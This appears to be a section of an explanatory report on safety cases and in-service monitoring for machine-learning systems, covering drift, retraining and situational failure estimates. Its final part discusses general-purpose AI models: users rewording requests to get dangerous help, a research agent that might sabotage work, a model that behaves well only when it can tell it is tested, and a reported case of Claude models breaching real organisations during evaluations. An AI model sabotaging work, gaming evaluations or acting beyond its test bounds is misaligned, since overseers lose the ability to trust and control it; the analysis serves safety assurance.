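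The monitor's threshold is also hard to defend. The team chose a value that rejected about as many validation images as there were unfamiliar objects in them. Those objects were cylinders, which the team had added to 0.23% of the development images. Had the team added a different number of cylinders, it would have chosen a different threshold, even though the danger of missing a person would have been the same.

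The safety case includes the claim that SMIRK will continue to meet its requirements in operation, but supports it only with the system's design. That is understandable for a research demonstrator that nobody is allowed to use in a real car. The operator of a shuttle in service would have to measure whether the claim stays true.

### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator connects a measurement taken in service to a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to define such indicators. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, build an indicator from a metric, a threshold, and an exposure (the time or number of events over which the metric is counted).

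For the illustrative shuttle, the most obvious indicator would be the number of dangerous failures, with a threshold of one in 100,000 trips. At 50 trips a day, that is one failure in five and a half years, so the indicator would reveal a problem far too late. The number of snowy trips that go ahead is a better indicator. The operator has to prevent at least 60% of snowy trips to meet the target of 10⁻⁵, so at most 0.8% of completed trips can be snowy. The threshold would be 12 snowy trips in a month of 1,500.

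Indicators are erratic when they cover few operations. In an example from Denney and Pai, a safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%, and their indicator sets a limit of two failures in ten operations. A safeguard that still worked exactly 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of ten-operation periods, and staff might soon stop taking the indicator seriously.

### Practical drift

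Even a good safety case can become false if people change how they run the system, though the weather, route and software stay the same. Suppose the shuttle's dispatchers cancel trips at a 5% chance of snow, find that many of those trips would have been safe, and raise the threshold to 20%. A month later, they shorten the check of the stopping bays. Nothing bad happens, so both changes become routine. Denney and Pai use the established term "practical drift" for this process, in which people loosen safeguards to improve service and uneventful operation hides the increase in risk.

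Their example is an aircraft that taxis by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images of the runway. The danger is that it leaves the side of the runway. Several safeguards reduce this risk, including one that disconnects the neural network when the aircraft strays too far from the centre line, and emergency braking. The numbers are illustrative:

1. Before deployment, the estimated probability of leaving the runway is 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per taxi operation.
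2. To free the runway sooner, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before disconnecting the network. By the original rule, this safeguard then fails in four of ten operations.
3. Adding these results to the 32 flight tests lowers its estimated success rate from 75% to 71% (30 out of 42). The estimate of how often runway markings are obscured rises as well, and the risk becomes 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 1.5 times the original. The official risk category stays the same.
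4. The operator also delays emergency braking. The risk rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is 15 times the original, and Denney and Pai count this as a breach of the safety target.

(The original risk is already higher than the target of 10⁻⁶ that they use elsewhere in the example, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute figures.)

The change would hardly appear in the accident record. At the final level of risk, the aircraft would still have a 79% chance of completing 1,000 taxi operations without leaving the runway, compared with 98% at the start. The loosened safeguard is visible after ten operations only because the operator still counts failures by the original rule, as Denney and Pai insist. If the operator had changed the definition of a failure along with the procedure, the four failures might not have appeared in the data.

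An operator may still have good reasons to loosen a rule, and step 3 could be an acceptable trade-off. But the operator should then record the change in the safety case and recalculate the risk with all earlier changes included, since each change may look harmless by itself.

### Transferring assurance to a retrained model

Retraining creates a new model, so the old model's failure-free trips are not direct evidence about the new one. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023), from the York group behind AMLAS, proposes a way to keep part of the safety case. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others.

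Before deployment, engineers go through the safety case and create a monitor for each assumption that could become false. A speech recogniser trained on adult voices, for example, needs a monitor for children's voices. Or suppose an object classifier is 87% accurate on an object that the safety case assumes it meets once in ten hours. It then makes a mistake about once in 77 hours. If it met the object twice as often, it would make mistakes twice as often at the same accuracy, so a monitor should count the encounters.

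Some monitors can find errors without labelled data. For example, if a car reads a 30 mph sign while its satellite positioning places it on a British motorway, the car has probably misread something.

When a monitor raises an alarm, Picardi and colleagues expect people, rather than software, to assess which parts of the safety case are affected. The assessors may find that a new operating restriction is enough, in which case the model stays as it is and only the scope of the safety case changes. If the developers retrain the model, they repeat the relevant parts of AMLAS and recreate the monitors.

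The shuttle's route survey, weather profile and stopping-bay tests would probably still apply after the model is retrained. The bound based on 300,000 illustrative trips would no longer apply, because it describes the old software. The operator could use those trips only with an argument that the new version is no worse, and conservative Bayesian inference shows how much the result depends on that belief. Monitors that use the model's features would also need new thresholds, because retraining changes those features.

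Picardi and colleagues acknowledge the main difficulty, which is that nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. Keeping some layers fixed does not solve this, because the retrained layers can use the same features differently. For now, the method is better at preserving evidence about the environment than evidence about the model.

### Updating failure estimates by situation

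*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the ODD into combinations of conditions, such as "rain, night", and keeps a separate estimate for each. It updates the estimates as service data come in by counting how often a learned component succeeds and fails in each combination. The component can run in shadow mode, processing real data without controlling the vehicle.

With r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated success rate is

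(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the usual formula with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure added. The method also reports an uncertainty of 2/(r + s + 2), which is 1 without data and shrinks as data accumulate. If the situation is uncertain, the vehicle divides each result among the possible situations in proportion to its confidence in each. With 80% confidence in rain and 20% in dry weather, one failure counts as 0.8 failures in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. The overall figure is a weighted sum, as for the shuttle.

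Herd and colleagues applied this to an object detector on a large collection of driving images and measured what share of the people in the images the detector found.

| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 24,650 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 375 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 25% | 0.083 |

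The pooled figure of 65% does not show the weakness in fog. The figure for fog is very uncertain, since a sample of 22 people is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 44%. Even that range may be too narrow, because people in the same photograph share the same fog, so they are not independent trials. The sensible response is to restrict operation in fog or collect more data there, as Herd and colleagues suggest.

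Assigning results to the wrong situation does more damage than the researchers acknowledged. They moved some of the clear-day results into the fog category and concluded that such mistakes blur the differences between situations but do not lead to overconfidence, whereas their formulas suggest that the estimate can become both badly wrong and overconfident. If 1% of the clear-day results were counted as fog, the estimate for fog would double to 51%. If 10% were, the estimate would be 63%, and its uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.004.

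Dividing results between situations causes a similar error. Suppose the illustrative shuttle in city B always assigns 95% of a trip's result to the right category, snow or no snow, and 5% to the other. Because 98% of trips have no snow, those trips would supply most of the evidence in the snow category. The estimated failure probability in snow would therefore be 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻³.

The formula is also unsuitable for very rare failures. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ takes about a million trips in each situation, even if none fails. CUBICS is more useful for frequent errors, such as missing a person in one image, but the safety case still needs a separate argument about how often those errors lead to danger.

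### General-purpose AI models

The claims so far depend on a stated domain. The general-purpose AI model behind a chatbot or coding assistant has no comparable domain, because the same model may summarise a contract, answer a medical question and run commands on a server. Its developer can prohibit certain uses but cannot list all the others. The operational profile also changes with the model's capability, since people give harder tasks to more capable models.

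Some users deliberately look for failures, so their demands are not random draws from a profile. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests for dangerous help. Someone who tries 1,000 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting help at least once, if the attempts are independent.

Researchers have therefore proposed safety cases that rely less on knowing how people will use a model. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument for the most capable models: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model would behave well although it could cause one, and trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe.

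The argument from inability largely avoids the need for a profile. If a model fails at a dangerous task however people ask, it does not matter how often they ask. The evidence has to come from testers who try at least as hard as future users will. Better tools or prompting methods released after the tests would defeat the argument. Developers will also find it harder to make as models become more capable.

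An argument that a capable model will behave well has to connect its training with its use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work. The developers train it through debate, in which copies of the model criticise each other's answers before a judge. The safety case has four claims: the agent has learned to debate well, this makes it mostly honest, it will not become much less honest in deployment, and the setting can tolerate some errors.

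The sketch uses the claim about deployment in place of a match between the old and new profiles. To support that claim, the developers continue training the agent on the tasks it meets in use. This can correct frequent errors as the work changes, but it could come too late to prevent a single disastrous one, so the sketch also needs a setting where individual errors are tolerable. Another defeater would be a model that can tell tests from real work, since it could behave well only in the tests.

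Evaluations built from production traffic address part of this problem. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations* (OpenAI, 2025) describes tests in which a new model writes its own reply in real ChatGPT conversations. These tests resemble real use and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. They are a form of replayed operation and share its limits. The user's next message responded to the old model's reply, so a replay becomes less realistic after the new model's first reply. Past traffic also doesn't include uses that the new model will make possible.

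Scale is a further difficulty. If a check of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations finds no serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per conversation. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 3,000 serious failures daily.

Testing relies on assumptions about the limits of the test environment, and these can be false. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The evaluations were supposed to affect only test systems. A safety case that relied on this separation would have contained a false claim about its domain for months. Developers therefore need to check such limits from outside the test environment,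 before each evaluation and while it runs.
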